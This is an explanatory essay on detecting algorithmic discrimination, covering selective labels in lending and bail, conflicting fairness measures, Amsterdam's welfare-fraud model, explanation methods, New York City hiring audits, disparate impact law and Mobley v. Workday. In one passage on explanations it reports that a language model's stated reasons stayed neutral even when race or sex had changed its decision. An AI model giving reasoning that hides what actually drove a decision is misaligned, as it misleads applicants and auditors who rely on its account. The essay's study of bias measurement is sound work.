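
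A developer's changes can also spread a new bias to every user. Post-training turned a 6.5-point bias against Black applicants in IBM's Granite 4 into a 1-point preference for them, but created a 10-point bias against older applicants.

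## Why outcomes do not show how good the decisions are

Researchers found biases in language models by submitting the same application under different names. An organisation that uses a model is more likely to judge it by results, such as how many borrowers repay or how well new staff perform. These results can look equally good for two groups even when the model treats one of them much worse.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and 700 in each group would repay it. The lender approves 600 people from A and 300 from B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay.

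| | Group A | Group B | Can the lender see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 300 | Yes |
| Approved and repaid | 540 (90%) | 270 (90%) | Yes |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 160 | 430 | No |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 23% | 61% | No |

The lender can see that it approves half as many people from B. It can defend this by saying that fewer of them were creditworthy, and its records can't disprove the claim. If only 350 people in B would have repaid, the lender could still have approved 300 and collected from 270, and its records would be the same. It would then have refused 80 of the 350 who would have repaid, or 23%, the same share as in A.

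This can happen even if the lender is not prejudiced. If people in B have shorter credit histories, fewer of them can show that they are a good risk, and those who can will repay as reliably as borrowers from A.

### What refused applicants would have done

The lender sees repayment only from people it approved, so its records have selective labels (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017, cited in Chang and Wiens). More records of the same kind don't help. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

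Without further assumptions, the lender can only set limits on the share of creditworthy applicants it refused. Anywhere from none to all of the 700 people it refused in B would have repaid, so between 270 and 970 of B's applicants were creditworthy, and the lender refused between 0% and 72% of them. For A, the range is 0% to 43%. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show whether the lender refused a larger share of creditworthy applicants in A or in B.

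Differences between loan officers can narrow these bounds. Suppose the lender assigns applications to officers at random, so that each sees a similar mix of people, and one lenient officer approves 65% of B's applicants, of whom 80% repay. At least 52% of B's applicants must then be creditworthy, because that many repaid her loans. If everyone she refused would also have repaid, the share would be 87%, so that is the upper limit. Among the lender's 1,000 applicants from B, between 520 and 870 are therefore creditworthy. The lender gave loans to 270 of them, so it refused between 48% and 69% of B's creditworthy applicants. The lowest possible refusal rate for B is now above the highest for A, so, sampling error aside, the lender refuses creditworthy people in B more often.

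To get a single figure for how many of B's applicants would repay, the lender has to extend the pattern. Officers who approve 30% of B's applicants see 90% repay, and the one who approves 65% sees 80% repay. If repayment keeps falling at that pace, an officer who approved everybody would see 70% repay, which is the true rate in this example. The estimate also assumes that officers affect repayment only by approving or refusing, which would be false if lenient officers also gave borrowers more time to pay.

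Random approval avoids both assumptions. If the lender approved 100 of the 700 people it had refused in B, chosen at random, about 61 would repay and 39 would default. Allowing for chance, the lender could then estimate that it had refused between about 57% and 65% of the creditworthy people in B. A lender might accept the 39 bad loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random.

Analysts can assume, as Li and colleagues did when they reweighted interview results, that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded features. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Chang and Wiens point out that sharp cutoffs leave gaps in the data. If a lender never approves anyone with an income below £15,000, it has no borrowers who resemble those applicants. If approval is rare but possible, reweighting counts a borrower who had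 a 1% chance of approval as 100 people, so a few unusual borrowers can determine the result.

### Bail decisions in New York

New York's bail courts resemble the example of lenient and strict loan officers. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) analysed 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants before trial. The economists wanted to know how much of this gap would remain between defendants who would behave the same way if released. They counted a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime as misconduct, but nobody can observe whether defendants held in jail would have committed it.

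The courts rotate judges between shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random. Judges who release more people have a higher rate of misconduct among those they release, because they also release riskier defendants. The economists extended this pattern, separately for each race, to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

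Those two estimates make it possible to calculate the missing rates. According to the records, 20.4% of all white defendants were released before trial and engaged in misconduct. Dividing that by the estimated 34.6% of white defendants who had misconduct potential gives 59%, the share of that group whom judges released. The other rates are calculated the same way.

| | White | Black | Gap in points |
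|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants released | 76.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Released, among those who would not engage in misconduct | 86.1% | 82.3% | 3.8 |
| Released, among those who would | 59.0% | 53.0% | 6.0 |

The study's measure is the average of the last two gaps,

Δ = Δ₀(1 − μ) + Δ₁μ,

where Δ₀ is the gap among defendants who would not engage in misconduct, Δ₁ the gap among those who would, and μ the share of all defendants who would, about 39%. This gives 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for the court and time of each hearing, which lowered the overall gap to 6.8 points and Δ to 4.2. By this estimate, 62% of the disparity in release rates affects people with the same misconduct potential, and differences in risk account for the other 38%.

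The result depends only slightly on extending the pattern beyond the judges who exist. The most flexible of three methods gives the figure of 4.2 points, while a straight line and a simple curve both give 5.4. The economists also calculated bounds without extending the pattern. Δ lies between 2 and 9 points using judges who release 80% of defendants, and between 4 and 7 using judges who release 90%. For the disparity to disappear, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 17 points higher than white defendants', almost twice the estimated difference.

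Many studies instead compare defendants with similar criminal records and charges. Doing that here would have lowered the estimate by 0.7 points. The lower figure would be misleading if police and prosecutors had treated Black people more harshly in the past. That discrimination would then affect bail decisions partly through longer criminal records, and controlling for those records would hide this effect.

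The method still treats new arrests as an accurate record of new offenses, so part of the difference in risk may come from biased policing. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that even a Δ of zero would not show that release decisions are free of this bias.

### The same test for a model

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method to a model. They trained it on released defendants from the same courts, without race, ethnicity or sex as inputs, and had it recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the same share the judges released. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The judges' gap was 4.2 points, so the model amplified the disparity relative to the judges. This result is consistent with the earlier New York simulation by Kleinberg,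 Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which a model could reduce racial disparities, because that reduction had to be built into the release rule.

A developer who tested the model only on released defendants would have found a gap 1.2 points smaller. Selective labels therefore hid only a small part of the disparity in this case, but the developer would have needed the correction to know that.

A follow-up by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traces such a gap to individual inputs. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the difference in scores between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential is

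Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ,

where Γₖ is the racial difference in input k among such defendants and βₖ is the weight the model gives to it. Suppose Black defendants are 10 points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the model adds 20 points of risk for a conviction. That input alone raises Black defendants' scores by 2 points on average.

In the New York data, a conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the disparity. To remove the disparity, the economists subtracted Γₖ from each input for Black defendants before fitting the model, with almost no loss of accuracy. It is unclear whether this remedy is legal, because it uses race explicitly.

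### A test set with the same mistakes

Developers usually test a model on historical data held back from training, so a biased target distorts the test too. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women who apply for a job are capable, but recruiters recorded only 200 of them as suitable. A model that copies the recruiters gets a perfect score on these records while missing half the capable women. A model that finds all 400 appears to make 200 mistakes and scores only 80%, so the developer will choose the model that copies the recruiters.

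Further testing on the same records cannot reveal label bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls it "fundamentally unobservable" in purely observational data, because a difference between groups could come from biased labels or be real. It suggests comparing the target with other measures of the same thing, as researchers did when they compared patients' costs with their illnesses. Experts can also re-examine a sample of cases in more detail, or researchers can run an experiment. Each remedy depends on a second judgement being less biased than the first, which a developer usually has to argue because it can't simply be measured.

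Random approval doesn't help here either, since, like exploration in hiring, it only collects more of the same biased ratings.

### Traits that nobody recorded

When an organisation has no record of its applicants' race, as at St George's, a common workaround is to guess each person's group from a name or address, but wrong guesses distort the comparison between groups.

Take the lender's approval rates of 60% for A and 30% for B, and suppose its guesses are right for 80% of the people in each group. Of the people it labels A, 80% really belong to A, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. The rate for people it labels B is 36%. A gap of 30 points has shrunk to 18. For two groups of equal size and guesses that are right with probability a in both,

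measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap.

If the lender knows that a is 0.8, it can divide 18 by 0.6 to get the true gap of 30 points. But this works only if the wrong guesses are unrelated to the decisions, which is doubtful when both depend on the same clues. Suppose the lender correctly labels everyone in A, but 20% of people in B have names and addresses typical of A and are labeled as A. If the discrimination depends on those clues, these people might be approved at 60%, the same rate as A, and the rest of B at 22.5%, which still averages 30% for B. The lender would then measure a gap of 37.5 points, which is already too large, and dividing it by any number between 0 and 1 would increase the error.

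Guessing also works badly for traits that are hard to infer from a name or an address, such as many disabilities. An organisation may have to ask people about these traits, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

### Too few people to tell

Even with good records, a real disparity can be too small to distinguish from chance. To compare two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, an organisation needs roughly

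n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. The number 7.85 reflects the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

For selection rates of 10% and 8%, n is about 3,200 people per group. This gap matters because the ratio of the two rates, 0.8, is right at US regulators' usual limit. An employer with 500 applicants from each group would detect it only about one time in five. A larger gap takes far fewer people to detect, about 430 per group for rates of 10% and 5%. Extra data on the majority help only up to a point. Even with unlimited records from the group selected at 10%, the employer would still need about 1,440 people from the group selected at 8%.

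Comparing error rates takes even more data, because a false positive rate is calculated only from people whose true answer is "no". Comparing combinations of traits, such as older Black women, divides the data further. Testing many groups also raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. If an organisation makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and there are no real differences, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

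A statistically insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that a small employer's model treats groups equally. The employer should report the range of gaps consistent with its data. With 500 people per group and observed rates of 10% and 8%, the range is from about 1.5 percentage points in favour of the second group to 5.5 points against it.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Even if an organisation solves these problems and knows the true outcome for everyone, it still has to decide what to compare. Suppose a model flags tax returns for inspection in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 200 returns contain errors, and in group B, 400 do. In both groups, the model flags 75% of the returns with errors, and 75% of the returns it flags do contain errors.

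| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty returns | 200 | 400 |
| Faulty returns flagged | 150 (75%) | 300 (75%) |
| Correct returns flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 50 of 800 (6.3%) | 100 of 600 (16.7%) |

Someone in B who files a correct return is more than twice as likely to be inspected as someone in A who does the same, even though the model treats the two groups identically by two measures.

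This follows from arithmetic that Chouldechova (2017) set out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a study of software that predicts reoffending. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are true cases. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The model correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly flags (1 − p)FPR. PPV is the first of these divided by their sum, and rearranging gives

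FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To lower B's false positive rate to A's 6.3%, the organisation would have to give up equal FNR or equal PPV. It could catch only 28% of B's faulty returns, or it could keep catching 75% but demand stronger evidence, so that 89% of the flags in B were right. The second option requires better information about B than the model has. Only equal base rates or perfect predictions remove the conflict.

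The identity helps explain how COMPAS can have calibrated scores but unequal false positive rates, but it doesn't establish which measure matters most. A person wrongly inspected will care about the false positive rate, and an inspector about how often a flag is right. The identity also uses recorded base rates, so if inspectors had looked harder for errors in B, part of the difference between 20% and 40% would come from their behaviour, and the conflict between the measures would be partly an artefact of the data.

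### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran into most of these problems while trying hard to be fair. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications to investigate. During an investigation, officials can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped a model called Smart Check would replace the caseworkers' first screening, flag fewer people and find more real problems.

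The model gave each application a score based on 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcode. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people staff had already chosen to investigate. The model learned to predict whether a case was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and had the city run its tests on the applicants' data.

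Before deploying the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

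Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

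These numbers imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Because these base rates differ, the measures could not all be equal under Chouldechova's identity. The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is practical because it requires the true outcome only for people the model flags. But equalizing it would not have protected blameless applicants equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants not worth investigating and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

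### Correcting one bias

The city then reweighted its training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the other cases it did the reverse. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases worth investigating. If each of the 60 counted as 0.88 of a case and each of the 45 as 1.17, with matching changes to the rest, the weighted share labelled worth investigating would be 52.5% in both groups. The model would then be less likely to treat features common among migrants as signs of a problem.

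This worked on the rechecked applications, where the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

Other disparities remained or grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong increased substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but better information about individual applicants could shrink several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. But reweighting adds no information about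 applicants, so a trade-off was likely here.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the results by nationality would not guarantee fairness to subgroups such as women with a migration background. Checking every such subgroup would have required far more applications than the city had.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

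More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model overestimated how common problems were and flagged too many people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain. The correction had been tuned to one set of past cases, which new applicants might not resemble.

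Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance alone would produce the same relative gap only about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could give reason to suspect a disparity of 22%, but it could not measure the disparity precisely or show that the model had none.

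The city also had trouble making the comparison that mattered most to applicants. Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the first screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare its biases with the caseworkers'. (The account published by the Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications.)

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023, the official responsible for social affairs stopped the project. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants.

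Outsiders could examine the failure because Amsterdam had kept its code and data and cooperated with the outsiders. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store such records, and warn that without them, models could make discrimination even harder to detect. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

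## What explanations, audits and lawsuits reveal about an opaque model

Amsterdam opened its welfare model to outsiders, and they still could not fully explain why its bias reversed. Most people who apply for a job or a loan have far less information, often just a refusal. They can ask for an explanation, or someone can test the model from outside, audit it or sue the company. A discriminatory model can appear fair under any of these methods, because each reveals only part of what the model does.

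### Secrecy, skill and complexity

A system is opaque when people cannot see how it reached a decision. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three causes. Companies and governments deliberately keep some systems secret. Most people lack the technical skill to understand a system even if they have access to it. And some machine learning models are so large and intricate that even experts can't follow them.

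Publishing a model's code ends the secrecy, but the model may still be too complex to understand. The admissions program at St George's was simple enough for one member of staff to adjust by hand, but applicants could not see it, and it took two insiders to report it. Anyone can download the weights of some language models, but nobody can tell by reading those billions of numbers whether a model will mark down an older applicant. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that even the experts who built a system may not know how it will behave on real data.

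The law often protects companies' secrecy. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that intellectual property now hinders civil rights because companies can refuse to disclose proprietary software to the people it affects. Courts have denied defendants the source code of programs that produced the evidence against them. Companies have reasons for secrecy, since rivals could copy a published model and applicants could learn to manipulate its results.

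Some people never find out that there was a decision about them. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that let employers advertise jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. Katyal recounts that it was hard to identify people who could complain. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," their lawyer said. A bank customer who gets an automatic refusal at least knows the result, but she doesn't know the reason or whether the bank refuses women more often than men, and the bank may not know either.

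### Forty harmless details

A disparity can be hard to see even in a fully transparent model. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch insurers charged some drivers more because their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. The law does not protect people from discrimination by apartment number, and the formula doesn't show who lives in those apartments.

Many details like this can add up to a large disparity. Suppose the shop chain's model adds up n features with equal weight. On each feature, the average man scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the average woman. The features follow bell curves and are independent of each other within each sex. The difference between the sexes grows in proportion to n, but the random variation in the total grows only with its square root. Measured in standard deviations of the total, the gap is therefore

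D = 0.1n/√n = 0.1√n.

The table shows what happens if there are equal numbers of men and women and the chain sets its threshold to invite 30% of the men.

| Number of features | Gap D | Best guess of sex from the total score | Women invited | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 52% right | 26.6% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 56% right | 20.0% | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 62% right | 12.4% | 0.41 |
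| 100 | 1.00 | 69% right | 6.4% | 0.21 |

With 40 features, the chain invites women less than half as often as men, yet any one feature is almost useless for telling the sexes apart. Removing one feature raises the share of women invited only from 12.4% to 12.5%, so someone who checked the features one by one would find nothing worth removing.

The example is extreme because every feature favours men, whereas real features would partly cancel out. It also doesn't prove the gap is unjustified, since the features might predict sales. But if a model is trained to predict whom recruiters invited in the past, and those recruiters preferred men, training will tend to favour whatever details distinguish the people they preferred.

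### What an explanation measures

Feature attribution, a common way to explain a model's output, divides a score among the features that produced it. One popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the idea to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method starts from the average applicant's score, reveals one applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. Because the change can depend on what is already known, it then averages over every possible order:

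φₖ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S and k) − v(S)].

φₖ is the contribution of feature k, and the sum runs over all n! orders of the n features. S is the set of features that come before k in each order. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among all applicants.

The woman the shop chain rejected scored 0.34. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.50 and the model uses only two features, a career gap and a history of part-time work. Revealing only the gap lowers the score to 0.42, revealing only the part-time work lowers it to 0.46, and revealing both lowers it to 0.34.

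| Order | Effect of the career gap | Effect of part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Career gap revealed first | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Part-time work revealed first | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The two averages add up to 0.16 points, the difference between her score and the average. This describes the calculation correctly and could help her, because she can ask the chain to fix its records if she never had a career gap.

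Her sex does not appear in the explanation because it isn't an input. To suspect sex discrimination, she would have to know that career gaps and part-time work are more common among women. The explanation also doesn't show whether the target is fair. A model that copies prejudiced recruiters and a model that accurately predicts sales could both take 0.10 off her score for the gap. The numbers also depend on whom the chain compares her with. If it compared her only with other people who had career gaps, her gap would contribute nothing.

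Short explanations are even less informative when a disparity comes from many features. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and the official commentary on the rule, Regulation B, suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. In the model with 40 features, any four account for a tenth of the gap between men and women, and each would look trivial. Explanations can also be made misleading, so one that shows no bias deserves some suspicion if the company providing it has something to lose. A language model's written reasoning is no more reliable. Karvonen and Marks found that the stated reasons were neutral even when race or sex had changed the decision.

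A tester can learn more from attributions by combining them. For each of the 40 features, the chain could calculate the difference between the average contribution for men and the average for women. Because each person's contributions add up to the difference between that person's score and the overall average, these 40 differences add up to the gap between men's and women's average scores. Arnold and colleagues used a similar sum to trace a racial gap in bail scores to the model's inputs. The chain would need to know applicants' sex to do this, and it would still have to decide whether each contribution was justified.

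### Testing from outside

Matched applications, like those in the correspondence experiments, can test a model despite all three kinds of opacity, because the tester doesn't have to see or understand it. A reliable difference in replies proves that the changed trait affected them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar test that didn't involve job applications, in which Datta and colleagues simulated internet users who declared themselves male or female. Google showed the simulated men more advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The experiment established that the declared sex affected which advertisements appeared, but not why.

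Changing only one thing is the method's strength but also its main weakness. The model with 40 features doesn't use names, so a man's and a woman's otherwise identical applications always get the same score. The test finds no discrimination, even though the chain invites 30% of the men who really apply and 12.4% of the women. A tester could add a career gap to the woman's application, but the two applications would then differ in something an employer might legitimately consider.

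Testing through an employer's website is also slow and, like the experiment by Kline and colleagues, it can't easily separate the software's response from the staff's. More access solves some of these problems.

| What the tester has | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to fictitious applications | Whether a changed name changes the reply | Whether software or staff reacted to the name |
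| Unlimited use of the model | How any change in an application changes its score | How often real applicants have each feature |
| Real applicants' data, groups and scores | The actual disparity in each job | How rejected applicants would have performed |
| Training data, target and code | What the model predicts, and how a different target or set of features changes the disparity | Whether people recorded the target fairly |

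Obermeyer and colleagues needed nearly everything in the table for their hospital study. Patients' scores and medical records would have been enough to reveal the disparity, but the researchers also needed the software's target to find the cause and test a replacement. Such access puts personal data at risk, but an organisation can reduce the risk by running outsiders' tests itself, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports.

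### New York City's audits

New York City requires some employers to have their software tested. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group:

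impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

If the shop chain invites 30% of men and 22% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73. US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a selection method may be discriminatory. The chain would fail this test, but the city could not fine it for that, because Local Law 144 only requires employers to calculate and publish the ratio. The ratio also depends on whether one counts invitations or rejections. The chain rejects 70% of men and 78% of women, which gives a ratio of 0.70/0.78, or 0.90.

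For tools that produce scores, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger disparity among the top candidates. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and women score 0.2 standard deviations lower on average. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the chain sets its interview cutoff at the score that 10% of men exceed, only 6.9% of women exceed it, and the ratio is 0.69. The chain could publish the 0.85 ratio, which passes the four-fifths rule, while choosing whom to interview at a ratio that fails it.

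An audit can also hide a problem in particular jobs by pooling results across jobs, as happened for Black applicants in the pymetrics results. The city's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. They would therefore miss the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found in language models.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers called the result null compliance because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that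 posts no audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. In Britain, the employers that the ICO contacted often misjudged whether their own tools substantially assisted or replaced human judgement.

The city agency that enforces the law has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Complaints had gone to the wrong place, and the agency had checked published audits only superficially. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

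The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations. According to Mills, employers can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for a year could therefore cost an employer over $500,000, but only if someone detects the violations.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

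Under US law, proving that an employer deliberately treated people differently generally requires evidence of a discriminatory motive. A model has no motives, and its developers may never have thought about race. The hospital software could fall entirely outside such a rule unless someone chose cost as the target in order to disadvantage Black patients.

Disparate impact law deals with effects instead. A claimant has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, the employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve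 the employer's purpose with less harm. Such an alternative might resemble the models that Obermeyer and colleagues retrained to predict illness.

European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that it doesn't require intent either, but that an organisation can defend a disparity if it has an objective justification, meaning a legitimate aim pursued by proportionate means. He sees two weaknesses: it is hard to predict which justifications a court will accept, and victims must first show a disparity they usually cannot see.

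The US federal government has turned against disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes. The health department stopped using it under the same law in 2026.

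According to the executive order, the doctrine practically forces employers to consider race and keep their workforces racially balanced, because any imbalance could lead to ruinous liability. On this view, the doctrine causes the unequal treatment that civil rights law forbids. The Justice Department added that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination.

Defenders reply that the doctrine has never required equal numbers, since employers can justify a disparity, and that motives are very hard to prove when the prejudice lies in old records. The government's objection has some merit, because an employer that can't predict what a court will accept may find it safer to equalise its numbers. But liability for effects gives companies a reason to test their models. Under a rule that punishes only intent, a company would be safer not knowing whether its model disadvantaged anyone.

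The order does not repeal the doctrine. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and individuals can still sue under it. Some states have strengthened their own laws. Mills reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

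### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday in a closely watched test of disparate impact law for hiring software. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software, many of them to manage recruitment. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he argued that the software could infer his race from his historically Black college, his age from his graduation year and his mental disabilities from personality tests.

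A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs say that in 2024 employers received over 356 million applications through Workday and made over 27 million offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance, only about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But if the chance were 2%, about 13% of them would be, and Mobley's real chances are unknown. The case therefore depends on comparing groups of applicants, which requires data that no applicant has.

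The court first had to decide whether anyone could sue a software vendor for hiring discrimination. In January 2024 it dismissed the complaint because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but let him try again, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Before a hearing that May, the judge asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges, according to another firm, Epstein Becker Green. In July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The court has rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate, so only the disparate impact claims remain.

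In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. She did not find that the software discriminated. The standard at that stage is close to plausibility, and Workday could later ask her to split up the group. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend candidates. The judge pointed out that one of its tools rates how well an applicant's skills match a job, from "strong" to "low". She also reasoned that software can take part in a decision without being able to reject anyone by itself.

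The plaintiffs have since added claims about sex and claims under California law. They also allege that the software uses career interruptions and medical leave as proxies for disability, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin dismissed parts of the expanded complaint in March 2026. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss considers whether there would be a case if everything in the complaint were true. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the judge let the California claims and the disability claim continue. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

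The judge held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In the latest ruling, on 6 July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal that decision immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

| Question | What the applicants allege | What Workday replies | What the court has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decisions? | Software scores applicants and screens them out | Its customers control the process and decide | Nothing yet |
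| Does the software disadvantage protected groups? | Yes, by race, sex, age and disability | It looks only at qualifications | Nothing yet |
| Does it learn from biased records? | It learns from employers' existing staff | It does not | Nothing yet |
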